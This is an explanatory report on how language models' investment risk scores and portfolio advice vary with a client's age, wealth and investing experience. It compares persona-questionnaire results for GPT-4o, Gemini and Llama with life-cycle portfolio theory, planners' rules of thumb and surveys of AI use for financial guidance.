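# How language models' financial advice varies with a client's age, wealth and investing experience

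## What a risk score is and how a language model comes to give one

A risk score is a number that places an investor somewhere between cautious and aggressive. Financial advisers get it from a questionnaire or from their own rating of the client, and use it to decide how much of the client's money should go into stocks. Over long periods, stocks have usually earned more than bonds or cash, but they can lose much of their value within months. People now also ask general-purpose language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, how much risk to take. Researchers who tested such models in 2025 and 2026 found that the answer varies with the client's age, wealth and investing experience, by amounts that depend on the model and on what else the client writes.

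That finding leaves open how much the scores and portfolios differ between clients, whether the differences match what financial planners recommend, and whether they are fair. A large difference can be good advice, since a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old should usually own different portfolios. A difference that matches what planners recommend on average can still be unfair to an individual, such as a 60-year-old with a generous pension who gets the portfolio of a typical 60-year-old.

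### From questions to a portfolio

An adviser often starts with a form. The American broker Charles Schwab publishes one together with its scoring rules, which is why Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, picked it for their experiments. It has seven multiple-choice questions. Two concern time: how long the client will keep the money invested, and over how many years the client will then spend it. The other five cover

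- how much the client knows about investing;
- how willing the client is to take risk, compared with the average;
- which kinds of investment the client owns or has owned;
- what the client would do after a loss, from selling everything to buying more;
- which balance of possible gain and possible loss the client would accept.

The two answers about time produce a time horizon score, and the other five produce what Schwab calls a risk tolerance score. Together, the scores put the client in a category such as "moderate" or "moderately aggressive".

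The firm then pairs each category with a mix of stocks, bonds and cash. The most important number for risk is the equity share, the percentage of a person's financial assets in stocks or stock funds. If a firm gives its moderate clients an equity share of 60%, a moderate client with $50,000 holds $30,000 in stocks. If stocks then fall by a third and everything else keeps its value, the client loses $10,000, a fifth of the total. An equity share of 80%, which is 20 percentage points higher, would raise the loss to about $13,300.

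The arithmetic is simple, but each firm chooses the points for each answer, the borders between categories and the investment mix for each category. A score of 25 on one firm's form therefore can't be compared with a 25 on another's. A change in the score changes the portfolio only if it moves the client into a different category, which can take one point or several, depending on how close the client is to a border. So evidence that a language model gives two clients different risk scores doesn't show that it would recommend different investments to them.

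### Risk tolerance and risk capacity

Risk tolerance is how much investment risk a person is willing to take. Risk capacity is how much loss a person can afford, given income, wealth, commitments and time. Suppose a 64-year-old man has traded shares for thirty years and bought more in every crash. He retires next year with $90,000, rents his home and will need the savings to cover part of the rent. His tolerance is high because losing a third of the money would not upset him much, but his capacity is low because that loss would leave him unable to pay his rent. An adviser who considered only his temperament would put nearly everything in stocks. Suitability, the legal requirement that investment advice fit the client's circumstances, aims and knowledge, obliges the adviser to consider his need for rent money too.

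Schwab's form captures capacity only in part. Its questions about time bear on capacity, because money that the client needs soon has little chance to recover from a fall, but none of its questions cover age, income, savings, debts or dependants. The risk tolerance score also reflects more than tolerance. It includes knowledge and past holdings, and someone who has never had money to invest will score low on both, however bold they are. The question about willingness comes closest to measuring tolerance itself. A client's own reply to a question of that kind is the stated risk answer.

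This form gives no points for wealth. If a model's score on it rises when researchers describe the investor as wealthy, the model must have chosen higher-scoring answers about knowledge, holdings, willingness or losses. It has then treated the investor's capacity to take risk as tolerance for risk, and the score would overstate the tolerance of a rich but nervous client.

### How a language model produces an answer

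A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to give useful replies in conversation. It writes a reply one piece at a time, adding each piece to the text before calculating the next. The risk score it gives is not based on a scoring table unless someone includes one in the prompt, the text the model responds to.

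At each step the software normally picks the next piece by a weighted random draw, which is why the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the model gives "average" a probability of 70% and "above average" a probability of 30% on the question about willingness. In 100 fresh conversations, about 30 will contain "above average". That answer stays in the conversation and changes the probabilities for later questions, so one early draw can move later answers in the same direction. Developers and researchers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At low values, the software almost always picks the most likely piece. Rewording the prompt can still change the answer, because it changes the probabilities.

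Some models' scores vary much more between runs than others'. Cho and colleagues asked each of three models released in 2024 the same seven questions 100 times, starting a new conversation each time and giving no details about the investor. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores were practically the same in every run, Llama 3.1's varied somewhat, and GPT-4o's varied most. In 7 of GPT-4o's 100 runs, the imaginary investor planned to invest for five years or less, which never happened with the other two models. A person who asks once sees only one of these possible answers. Researchers who average 100 answers can detect a difference between two kinds of client that is smaller than the difference between two answers to the same client, so a statistically solid difference may still be too small for any single user to notice.

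To see how the answer depends on the client, researchers often use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person. In their persona experiment, Cho and colleagues changed only the first line of the prompt, for example to "Suppose you are an individual investor in your 50s". The model itself stays the same, but the added words make some answers more likely than others, presumably because the training text links people in their fifties to some financial choices more than others.

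### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Researchers have given language models three kinds of task. The differences are easier to see with one example client, a 58-year-old teacher with $300,000 in savings, a secure pension and no investing experience.

Researchers can tell the model to answer a questionnaire as the teacher. The score then reflects how such a teacher would probably reply, based on the model's training. If most real 58-year-old teachers with no investing experience call themselves cautious, cautious answers are accurate, whether or not caution is good for this teacher. Social scientists also use models this way, as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) treats that work as a separate line of research from studies of models as advisers.

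Researchers can instead describe the teacher to the model and ask it for a risk score, say from 1 to 10. The model is then doing the job of an adviser's assistant, so a good score should take capacity into account. The pension might justify a higher score than the teacher would choose. A score of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular equity share unless the researchers supply a rule.

The teacher can instead ask what to do with the money, and the model recommends a portfolio. Choukhmane and colleagues studied this task with prompts that a sample of 1,000 US adults wrote in their own words, mainly using OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. The replies were in prose, so the researchers needed a second language model to convert them into percentages, another step that can change the numbers. Prose can also include advice that a risk score can't express, such as keeping some cash aside before buying any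 stocks. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), a press release about the study, 83% of the replies mentioned liquidity (money available at short notice), although only 6% of the people had mentioned it.

A model could easily behave differently from one task to the next. It might give timid answers when playing the teacher, because novices tend to describe themselves as timid, but advise the teacher to hold the same 60% in stocks that popular books and websites suggest to almost everybody. The information it receives can also differ, since a researcher's persona prompt always contains the characteristic under study, while a real person may forget to give their age or may mention a mortgage that changes the whole answer. So we can't tell from a steep fall in questionnaire scores between young and old personas how much less stock the model would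 recommend to an older client. Questionnaires and ratings are easy to run and control, which makes them good for showing that a model responds to a characteristic at all. Recommendations are better evidence of what might happen to people's money.

### How many people ask, and about what

Published estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance range from 7% to more than half, largely because pollsters asked different groups different questions. The firmest recent US figure comes from Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those who had sought it used AI tools, or 13% to 14% of all adults. Gallup polled 5,075 people aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points for the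 full sample, according to Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*. Among those who had sought guidance, about a quarter of people born after about 1980 had used AI, compared with 16% of Generation X (born roughly 1965 to 1980) and 7% of baby boomers.

The evidence that half of all Americans do this is much weaker. The claim appears in the MIT Sloan press release, and Choukhmane and colleagues trace it to a July 2025 survey by the market research company J.D. Power. In J.D. Power's *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025), 51% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. But 51% was also the share who used AI tools to find information of any kind, and 72% used them at least occasionally for banking and financial services. These percentages cannot all describe the same group of people. Most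 likely only AI users answered the later questions. If so, about 26% of all consumers (51% of 51%) had sought financial advice or information from AI. J.D. Power's *U.S. Consumers Increasingly Turn to Non-Bank Sources for Financial Advice* reports that two months later, 14% of 4,000 consumers named AI tools or chatbots as a usual source of financial advice. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Financial Advice Sought By Financially Stressed* gives a figure of 53% for J.D. Power's March 2026 survey, again without making clear who answered.

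Other polls also suggest that the larger number is too high. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that only about half of US adults used chatbots for any purpose. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, and some people may think of those when a pollster mentions "AI tools". At the low end, *The Early Adopters*, by Walster and Waters, put the share who had used a chatbot for financial advice at 7% in 2025, up from 3% a year earlier.

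British figures are just as far apart. TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025) reports Lloyds Banking Group's finding that 56% of adults had used AI in the past year for budgeting, saving or information about money, a category broad enough to include almost any question involving a price. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, commissioned a narrower survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* found that 16% were using AI for at least one personal finance task.

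Investing is a common topic, but saving and credit are more common. J.D. Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* lists saving strategies first in the July 2025 survey, at 45%, then credit scores and credit cards at 41%, and investing, budgeting and general financial education at 36% each. In the FCA's survey, 72% of those who used AI for personal finance had it summarise or explain things, and 61% had it suggest what they should do based on information they provided, which is close to the recommendation task. Most people who used AI while choosing a financial product compared its output with other sources, and a minority simply followed its suggestion.

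Four in five less experienced investors have used AI for help with investing, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* (July 2026). The survey covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who either owned investments or were considering them, so the figure is weak evidence about the wider public.

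## What planning norms say about age, wealth and experience

To judge whether a language model is right to give two clients different portfolios, we need to know how different the portfolios should be. Economists answer this with life-cycle theory, which describes how saving and investing should change over a lifetime. Choukhmane and colleagues use it as the benchmark for the lifetimes they simulate. Financial planners and regulators use rules of thumb, scoring forms and lists of facts that an adviser should know about a client. The two groups mostly agree about age but often disagree about wealth. Experience barely appears in the economists' formulas.

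### The base share and human capital

The theory starts with an investor who has no job and lives off investments. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, worked out how such a person should divide money between a risky asset, such as stocks, and a safe one:

equity share = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is how much more stocks earn per year than the safe asset. Volatility is the typical size of the yearly swings in stock returns, and variance is its square. Risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes uncertainty about future spending. Someone with a risk aversion of 5 would give up about 2.4% of their spending to avoid a coin toss between spending 10% more and 10% less.

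If investors expect an excess return of 5%, volatility is 18% and risk aversion is 5, the variance is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324. The equity share, called the base share here, is then 0.05 / (5 × 0.0324), or about 31%.

In Merton's model, the share of money people should put at risk doesn't depend on their age or wealth. Merton assumed that one year's returns carry no information about the next year's, that people put the same percentage of their money at risk however rich they become, and that they earn no wages. Ameriks and Zeldes (2004) point out in *How Do Household Portfolio Shares Vary With Age?* that anyone who wants the share to vary with age has to drop at least one of the assumptions behind this result.

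The obvious one to drop is the missing wage. Merton (1971) added a wage that the investor is certain to receive. The investor should then work out the present value of all future wages, add it to current wealth and apply the base share to the total. This present value is the person's human capital. A certain wage is like a bond, because it pays a known amount every year, so a worker already owns a large safe asset before investing anything. Only the savings can go into stocks, which gives

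equity share = base share × (1 + human capital / financial wealth)

with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100% for people who neither borrow to invest nor bet against the market.

A young worker with $50,000 saved and future earnings worth $1 million today has $1.05 million in total. The base share of that total, about 31%, is about $324,000. This is more than she has saved, so she should put all her savings into stocks. An older worker with $500,000 saved and future earnings worth $250,000 has $750,000 in total. The same share comes to about $231,000, so he should put 46% of his savings into stocks. The two workers dislike risk equally, and their allocations differ only because of their earnings and savings.

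In practice, wages are uncertain. Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, solved a more realistic version of the problem by computer for 5,103 combinations of assumptions. They found that the same formula comes close to the exact answers if the investor discounts uncertain wages at a higher rate than certain ones. In one example, a 55-year-old with $1 million invested expects to earn $100,000 a year until she retires and then receive $40,000 a year in benefits. They discount her wages at almost 10% a year and her benefits at a little over 3%, so together these are worth about $925,000. Her base share is only 15.5%, because Choi and colleagues assume a lower return and higher risk aversion than in the example above. Counting her future wages and benefits raises it to 30%, while the exact answer is 33%.

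The theory is a much less reliable guide to the level of the stock share than to how it changes. Lowering the expected excess return from 5% to 3% cuts the base share from 31% to 19%, and doubling risk aversion halves it. Nobody knows the right return to expect. US stocks beat safe assets by 6.5% a year between 1926 and 2024, but the asset manager AQR, cited by Choi and colleagues, forecast a future figure of 1.9% (both are logarithmic returns, which run lower than ordinary ones). So the formula can't show that a language model is wrong to recommend 70% in stocks instead of 60%. It's more useful for checking whether the recommendation moves in the right direction when the client's circumstances change.

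### Age

The equity share should fall with age because human capital, the value of future earnings, shrinks with each year of work while savings usually grow. *Consumption and Portfolio Choice over the Life Cycle* (Cocco, 2005) finds that the best equity share still roughly declines over life in a model where wages are risky and people can't borrow against them. In that model, investors who ignore their wages altogether lose about ten times as much as those who ignore only the wage risk, unless there is some chance of a disastrous loss of income.

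Planners often defend the same advice with worse arguments. In *Why Should Older People Invest Less in Stocks Than Younger People?*, Jagannathan examines three: that stocks are less risky over a long period, that young people need high returns to meet large bills such as college fees, and that they have more years of earnings to recover from a loss. Only the earnings argument holds up, and only for people whose pay doesn't closely follow the stock market.

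Probably the most familiar claim is that stocks are less risky over long periods, and it's partly true. The average yearly return does get closer to its expected value over more years. But Ameriks and Zeldes explain that the total gain or loss becomes more uncertain, and people retire on the total. A long horizon would help if stocks tended to rebound after falling, but economists disagree about whether they do. Even then, the investor should buy more when prices are low, which is different from selling a little each year as they age.

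In *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model*, Bodie, Merton and Samuelson (1992) give another good reason for the young to take more risk. A 35-year-old who loses money in a crash can work longer hours or retire later, options a 75-year-old usually doesn't have. Planners say the younger person has more risk capacity.

There are exceptions, and some affect many people. The simplest is a market crash. If the older worker's savings fall from $500,000 to $350,000 in a year while his remaining earnings fall only from $250,000 to $225,000, his equity share should rise from 46% to 51%, even though he is a year older.

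The age pattern can reverse for workers whose earnings follow the stock market. For them, Choi and colleagues subtract a term from the formula, equal to human capital divided by financial wealth, multiplied by a sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.35 means that when stocks rise or fall by 1%, the worker's long-run pay tends to move by 0.35% in the same direction. With that sensitivity, the older worker's share drops from 46% to 29%. The young worker's drops from 100% to zero, because her human capital already exposes her to more stock market risk than she wants. The pattern reverses whenever the sensitivity is larger than the base share.

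For the average US household, the year-to-year correlation between pay and stock returns is practically zero, according to an estimate that Choi and colleagues cite. Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007), in *Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle*, argue that yearly figures miss a longer-term link, because wages and company dividends could drift apart for a few years and still move together over decades. In their model, young workers should own no stocks, and the equity share peaks about seven years before retirement. The evidence for such a link is thin. Data from 1929 to 2004 support it but the postwar years alone don't, and if the link takes 20 years to show, 60 years of data amount to about three independent observations. The result also depends on risk aversion, since the young should stay out of the market if their risk-aversion coefficient is 5 but invest heavily if it is 3.

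The exception may matter most for people on low pay. Scott, Shoven and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that lower earners' wages move more closely with the stock market. In *Life Cycle Portfolio Choice with Human Capital and Social Security*, they find that the best portfolios for these workers can differ greatly from the standard age pattern.

Small savings are another reason to start investing in stocks late. A 22-year-old who puts $1,000 in stocks can expect to earn about $50 a year more than in a safe account, which may not justify the fees and the effort of learning how to invest. This helps explain what Fagereng, Gottlieb and Guiso found in 15 years of Norwegian tax records, in *Asset Market Participation and Portfolio Choice over the Life-Cycle*. The proportion of households that owned stocks rose to about 60% by age 45 and dropped after retirement. Those who owned stocks kept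 just under half their financial wealth in them until retirement approached, then cut that share by almost one percentage point a year to about 30%. Ameriks and Zeldes found no such gradual decline in American data, where nearly half the members of one large pension plan made no active change to their portfolios in nine years. Households can be wrong or inattentive, so neither result establishes what people ought to do.

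Planners simplify all this into rules based only on age. The best known, "100 minus age", puts 70% of a 30-year-old's portfolio in stocks and 30% of a 70-year-old's. In 2001 the fund company Vanguard suggested holding 80% in stocks up to age 49, 60% in the fifties, 40% from 60 to 74 and 20% after that. Target-date funds apply such a schedule automatically. The client picks a fund labelled with a retirement year, and its managers reduce the share in stocks as that year approaches. In the funds that Ameriks and Zeldes looked at in 2004, that share fell by 0.5 to 3 percentage points a year.

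These rules use age as a stand-in for the ratio of human capital to savings, but that ratio varies widely among people of the same age. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, a fairly cautious 45-year-old should hold only stocks if her savings are less than 1.6 times her yearly income. If her savings are 2.4 times her income, she should hold 75% in stocks, the typical level of a target-date fund for her age. The "100 minus age" rule gives her 55%, which is right only if her savings are 3.8 times her income.

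Choi and colleagues also worked out how much people lose over a lifetime by following simple rules, as a percentage of everything they spend. Following "100 minus age" leads to a loss of 2.00% on average, compared with 3.75% for a constant 60% in stocks and 0.06% for their own formula. They calculated these losses by assuming the theory is right, so the figures don't test it. Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, in *Simple Allocation Rules and Optimal Portfolio Choice Over the Lifecycle*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that the best equity share falls with age, but more slowly and by less than in current funds, and that it varies a lot with wealth.

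### Wealth

Two 45-year-olds who each expect future earnings worth $500,000 today would get different equity shares if one had saved $250,000 and the other $1 million. With a base share of 31%, the formula gives the first an equity share of 93% and the second 46%. The richer one would still own more stock, about $463,000 against $231,000. But a crash that halved stock prices would cost her far more relative to her expected future earnings, so she should put a smaller percentage of her savings in stocks.

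This result is the opposite of what most people would guess, and it depends on the two having equal future earnings. If the richer one's future earnings were also four times as large, both would get 93%. A prompt that describes a client only as "wealthy" doesn't specify future earnings, so the client could be a surgeon with decades of high pay ahead or someone who has just sold a business and stopped working.

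Planners usually give the richer client more stocks. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) wrote a scoring key for risk appetite based on regulators' standards, academic research and industry practice. A client gets 2 points for liquid net worth (assets they could quickly turn into cash, minus debts) above $500,000 and loses 1 point if it is below $100,000. High income also adds points. The argument for this approach is based on how losses affect poorer clients.

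Someone who needs a minimum amount to live on can't afford to gamble with it. In a model that Ameriks and Zeldes describe, the investor puts enough in safe assets to guarantee that minimum, the spending floor, and invests the rest according to Merton's formula:

equity share = base share × (1 − floor / wealth)

If the floor requires $150,000, a person with $200,000 should hold 8% in stocks and a person with $1 million should hold 26%. The share rises with wealth but never exceeds 31%, the base share that suits the client's attitude to risk. A floor is therefore a good reason for a poor client to hold less in stocks, but it doesn't justify raising a rich client's holding above the base share.

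Future earnings can pay for the floor too. Merton's 1971 solution allows for both, and the equity share becomes

base share × (1 + (human capital − floor) / financial wealth)

Extra savings lower the recommended equity share if a person's future earnings more than cover their basic needs, and raise it otherwise. So the economists' surprising result applies to a worker with a secure job, and the planners' intuition applies to a retiree who pays the rent out of savings. A retiree with a generous pension is in the same position as the worker, because the pension works like a guaranteed wage.

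Risk capacity is a looser version of the same idea and has the same limit. A client with $2 million can usually afford a large loss but may see no reason to risk one, and very large financial commitments would reduce that capacity.

The other main argument is that people become less averse to risk as they get richer, and so willingly risk a larger percentage of their money. Wachter and Yogo (2010), in *Why Do Household Portfolio Shares Rise in Wealth?*, explain that a rich household can cut back on luxuries such as restaurant meals, which hurts less than giving up basics such as groceries, as a poor household would have to. In their model, people with higher lifetime income should hold a larger share of their savings in stocks. Among people with the same lifetime income, though, those with more savings should still hold a smaller share, as in the basic formula.

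Richer Americans hold a slightly larger share of their financial assets in stocks. Wachter and Yogo studied households that already owned stocks, using surveys from 1989 to 2004. Among those aged 46 to 55, a 100% rise in net worth went with an increase of 1.58 percentage points in that share. On that estimate, households with ten times the wealth would have a share only about 4 points higher. The same 100% rise went with an increase of 3.56 points on a broader measure, all risky assets as a percentage of net worth. A similar pattern appeared among people with the same level of education.

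Comparing rich and poor households can't show that getting richer makes people take more risk, since the risk-takers may be the ones who became rich. In *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-varying Risk Aversion?*, Brunnermeier and Nagel used data that follow the same US families over time. When a family's wealth changed, the percentage it held in risky assets didn't, mostly because families were slow to adjust their portfolios. This looks like evidence against the theory that risk aversion falls as wealth rises. Wachter and Yogo answer that their simulated households, whose risk aversion falls by design, would also fail this test, because a temporary gain raises savings without raising lifetime income. Their answer is fair, but it leaves comparisons between households as the main evidence for the theory. Even if rich people do choose more risk, an adviser can ask whether a particular client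 does.

### Experience

Merton's formula does not include a client's knowledge of investing, but suitability rules do. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has Rule 2111, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) publishes suitability guidelines for firms in the EU. Under both, an adviser considers the client's investing experience along with factors such as age, finances, aims, time horizon and risk tolerance. Experience helps the adviser judge whether the client understands a product and how it can lose money. A beginner may not realise that an option can expire worthless, so recommending one could be unsuitable even if the client is wealthy and willing to take risks. Neither the rule nor the guidelines specify what share of a portfolio to hold in equities for a given level of experience.

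Scoring forms such as Schwab's account for experience indirectly, through points. In Chawla and colleagues' key, extensive knowledge adds 2 points and limited knowledge subtracts 2, a gap of 4 points. Clients under 30 and over 50 differ by only 2 points, and the highest and lowest bands of liquid net worth differ by 3. On forms like these, a beginner can end up in a more cautious category than an expert with the same finances and willingness to take risk.

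A lower equity share is hard to justify for a beginner who could buy a diversified fund. A broad index fund holds small stakes in hundreds of companies or more. Its owner needs to know that it can lose a large part of its value and take years to recover, which an adviser can explain in a few minutes. The owner doesn't need to be able to read a balance sheet. If the worry is that beginners buy things they don't understand, it makes sense to keep them away from options and single stocks without lowering their equity share.

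The effort of learning to invest is also a weak reason for beginners to hold fewer stocks. Ameriks and Zeldes mention research suggesting that this effort falls with experience, which would lead seasoned investors to own more stocks. But a one-time effort is a reason to stay out of the market entirely until there is enough money to make it worthwhile. It doesn't explain why a beginner who does invest should hold 30% in stocks instead of 60%. Advice that names one suitable fund also removes much of the effort.

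A better argument for caution is that beginners have never seen their own savings fall by a third, and some will overestimate their tolerance for losses and sell at the bottom. That would justify starting with somewhat less in stocks and raising the share once the client has held on through a bad year, but not keeping it low permanently. Some beginners also call themselves cautious only because investing is unfamiliar to them.

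Choi and colleagues calculate that never owning stocks costs people an average of 7.86% of lifetime spending, about twice as much as keeping 60% in stocks throughout. Owning only stocks costs even more, 11.85%, mainly because it is so bad for people who strongly dislike risk.

Beginners also tend to be young and to have little saved, and the norms conflict for such clients. Compare a 25-year-old beginner who has $20,000 with a 55-year-old expert who has $600,000. On age, net worth and knowledge, Chawla and colleagues' key gives the beginner 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 point and the expert 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. But life-cycle theory would normally give the beginner the higher equity share, probably 100%. Other items in the key, such as a long time horizon, would narrow the gap in scores but not close it.

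### Where the norms agree and conflict

Each prediction in the table assumes that everything else about the client stays the same.

| Characteristic | Norm | Effect on the equity share | Strength | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Life-cycle theory | Falls as human capital shrinks relative to savings | Strong for people with steady pay | Can reverse if pay follows the stock market |
| Age | "100 minus age" and target-date funds | Falls on a fixed schedule | Reasonable on average, poor for unusual savers | Often too low for middle-aged people with small savings |
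| Wealth | Merton's formula with human capital | Falls as savings rise | Strong if future earnings cover basic needs | Opposite to most scoring forms |
| Wealth | Spending floor and risk capacity | Rises with savings, up to the base share | Strong for people who live off their savings | Opposite to the basic formula |
| Wealth | Falling risk aversion | Rises with lifetime income | Disputed, and small in household data | Extra savings alone still lower the share |
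| Experience | Suitability rules | No fixed effect | Strong for complex products, weak for diversified funds | Scoring forms lower the share anyway |
| Experience | Scoring forms | Rises with knowledge | Weak if a diversified fund is available | Works against the age norm for young beginners |

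## Questionnaires answered by models in the role of an investor

The planning norms describe how a client's equity share should change with age, wealth and investing experience. Cho and colleagues tested whether the risk scores that language models produce change in the same way. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to each fill in Charles Schwab's questionnaire as an investor, then did this again with one extra detail about that investor, such as an age.

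### How the form turns answers into a portfolio

This experiment uses the form's risk tolerance score, which runs from 0 to 40, as its risk score. The points below come from *Risk Tolerance Investor Questionnaire* (2025), a version of Schwab's form published by the firm Sustainable Research and Analysis.

| Question | Points for each answer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of investments | None 0, limited 2, good 4, extensive 6 |
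| Willingness to take risk | Below average 0, average 4, above average 8 |
| Investments owned now or in the past | Cash 0, bonds 3, stocks 6, international funds 8 |
| Reaction to a 25% fall | Sell everything 0, sell some 2, do nothing 5, buy more 8 |
| Most acceptable range of outcomes | 0, 3, 6, 8 or 10, from the safest plan to the riskiest |

Only the highest-scoring investment counts on the question about holdings. In an example from Schwab's *Investor profile questionnaire*, someone who owns stock funds and once bought international securities gets 8 points.

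The two questions about time give a maximum of 18 points, to a client who will leave the money alone for 11 years or more and then spend it over another 11 or more. A chart combines the time score and the risk score into a category. With a time score of 3 or 4, any risk score up to 18 makes the client conservative. With a time score of 7 to 9, a risk score of 22 makes the client moderate. The chart has a single column for risk scores from 0 to 10, so differences within that range don't affect the category.

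In Schwab's *Assign a Target Asset Allocation to Your Portfolio*, stocks make up 20% of the conservative portfolio, 40% of the moderately conservative one, 60% of the moderate one, 80% of the moderately aggressive one and 95% of the aggressive one. Moving up one category therefore adds 15 or 20 percentage points to the share held in stocks.

### Scores without any personal details

Cho and colleagues first gave the models only the sentence "Suppose you are an individual investor" and instructions for answering. Over 100 runs, the risk score averaged 24.68 for GPT-4o, 20.00 for Gemini and 19.68 for Llama. The time scores were all close to the maximum, at 16.86, 18.00 and 17.69 respectively.

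These scores make GPT-4o's investor moderately aggressive and the other two moderate. Schwab's moderately aggressive portfolio holds 80% in stocks, and its moderate portfolio holds 60%. Between late 1970 and late 2024, the moderately aggressive portfolio lost 30.5% in its worst year and the moderate one lost 22.8%. The five-point difference changes the category because, for long-term investors, the border between these categories lies somewhere between 20 and 25.

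### Scores for investors of different ages, wealth and experience

Next, the researchers changed the first line of the prompt to mention an age group, a level of wealth or a level of investing experience, and again ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives the average risk scores.

| Investor in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
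| In their 20s | 29.86 | 24.09 | 23.33 |
| In their 30s | 26.97 | 24.00 | 20.31 |
| In their 40s | 23.32 | 22.00 | 20.97 |
| In their 50s | 19.87 | 21.05 | 15.20 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.18 | 8.05 | 7.13 |
| Average wealth | 19.20 | 17.00 | 18.51 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.56 | 31.00 | 30.81 |
| No investing experience | 9.64 | 9.00 | 5.15 |
| Some investing experience | 24.73 | 20.00 | 23.24 |
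| Professional investing experience | 26.78 | 26.04 | 24.09 |

The score falls by about 10 points for GPT-4o, 3 for Gemini and 8 for Llama when the investor's age goes from the 20s to the 50s. It rises by about 16 points for GPT-4o, 23 for Gemini and 24 for Llama when wealth goes from below average to above average. Scores for no experience and professional experience differ by about 17 points for GPT-4o and Gemini and 19 for Llama. Most of that difference is between "no" and "some" experience, where scores differ by 15 points for GPT-4o, 11 for Gemini and 18 for Llama.

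The age pattern has exceptions. Llama's investors in their 40s score slightly higher than those in their 30s, and Gemini's scores for the 20s and 30s are nearly the same. Gemini also gives every age group a higher score than an investor of unspecified age, which is odd if the unspecified investor is assumed to be between 20 and 60.

Other prompts described the investor only by attitude to risk. A "risk-averse" investor scored 11.42 with GPT-4o, 9.70 with Gemini and 8.95 with Llama, while a "risk-seeking" one scored between 34 and 39. A lower score means more caution, and all three models gave the investor with no experience a lower score than the risk-averse one.

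### What the significance tests can establish

Cho and colleagues checked the differences with two statistical tests. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce, given the variation inside the groups. The Kruskal–Wallis test ranks all the answers from lowest to highest and checks whether some groups tend to rank above others. It makes fewer assumptions about the data, which helps here because the answers come in a few fixed steps and vary much more in some groups than in others. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of differences at least this large if the groups were the same. For GPT-4o and Llama, nearly all the p-values on the five risk questions are below 0.01.

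Such small p-values are good evidence that the added words changed the model's answers. We can learn little about real clients from them, because the 100 runs all sample one model's answers to the same prompt. Running each prompt 1,000 times would shrink the p-values further without adding any clients. If a model gives almost the same answer every time, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Without personal details, Gemini's and Llama's risk scores differ by a third of a point and lead to the same portfolio, yet the p-value is zero to four decimal places on three of the five risk questions.

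Cho and colleagues used one sentence for each kind of investor and one questionnaire. Varying the wording and the questionnaire would be more informative. Other researchers have used different questionnaires, including Grable and Lytton's 13-question scale, which is popular with financial planners and which *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) applies to language models.

The order of the answers could matter too, since some models tend to pick whichever option comes first or last. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) asked 30 models 180 times each whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving as investors, and shuffled the options every time. Cho and colleagues don't mention shuffling, and Schwab's form always lists the most cautious answer first. A fixed order could push all of a model's scores up or down, but it's less likely to explain the gaps between investors, since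 it was the same for all of them.

### Experience

Much of the experience gap comes from the questionnaire itself. People with no investing experience have, by definition, only owned cash, and few of them would claim good knowledge. Such a person who would take average risks, do nothing after a 25% fall and choose the middle range of outcomes scores 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. Someone who gives the same three answers but has extensive knowledge and owns international funds scores 29. Although both feel the same about risk, if they are investing for the long term, Schwab's chart puts the expert at 80% or more in stocks and the beginner at 60% or less.

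The questions about knowledge and holdings can contribute at most 14 points to any gap. The models' gaps are larger, so at least 3 points for GPT-4o and Gemini, and at least 5 for Llama, must come from the questions about attitude. Gemini chose the same range of outcomes at every level of experience, so its attitude points come from the questions about willingness and the reaction to a loss.

The beginners the models played were also less willing to take risks than the one in the example. Llama's beginners averaged 5.15 points in total, so they can't have averaged more than about 5 of the 26 points available on the three attitude questions. The beginner in the example scored 15 on those questions.

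Under the norms, beginners should hold only a somewhat lower share of equities, and only at the start. The models' answers might still be a fair imitation of how beginners talk about themselves. But if the score were used to choose a portfolio, inexperience would count against the investor twice, first through the points for knowledge and holdings and then through the timid attitude the model adopts in the role of a beginner.

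### Wealth

The form has no question about wealth, so the whole gap comes from the different answers the models gave for richer and poorer people. Some of those differences are reasonable, since rich people are more likely to have owned international funds, for example. But even if knowledge and holdings contributed the full 14 points, about 2 points of the gap would remain for GPT-4o, 9 for Gemini and 10 for Llama. So the models portrayed richer people as more willing to take risk, as well as more experienced.

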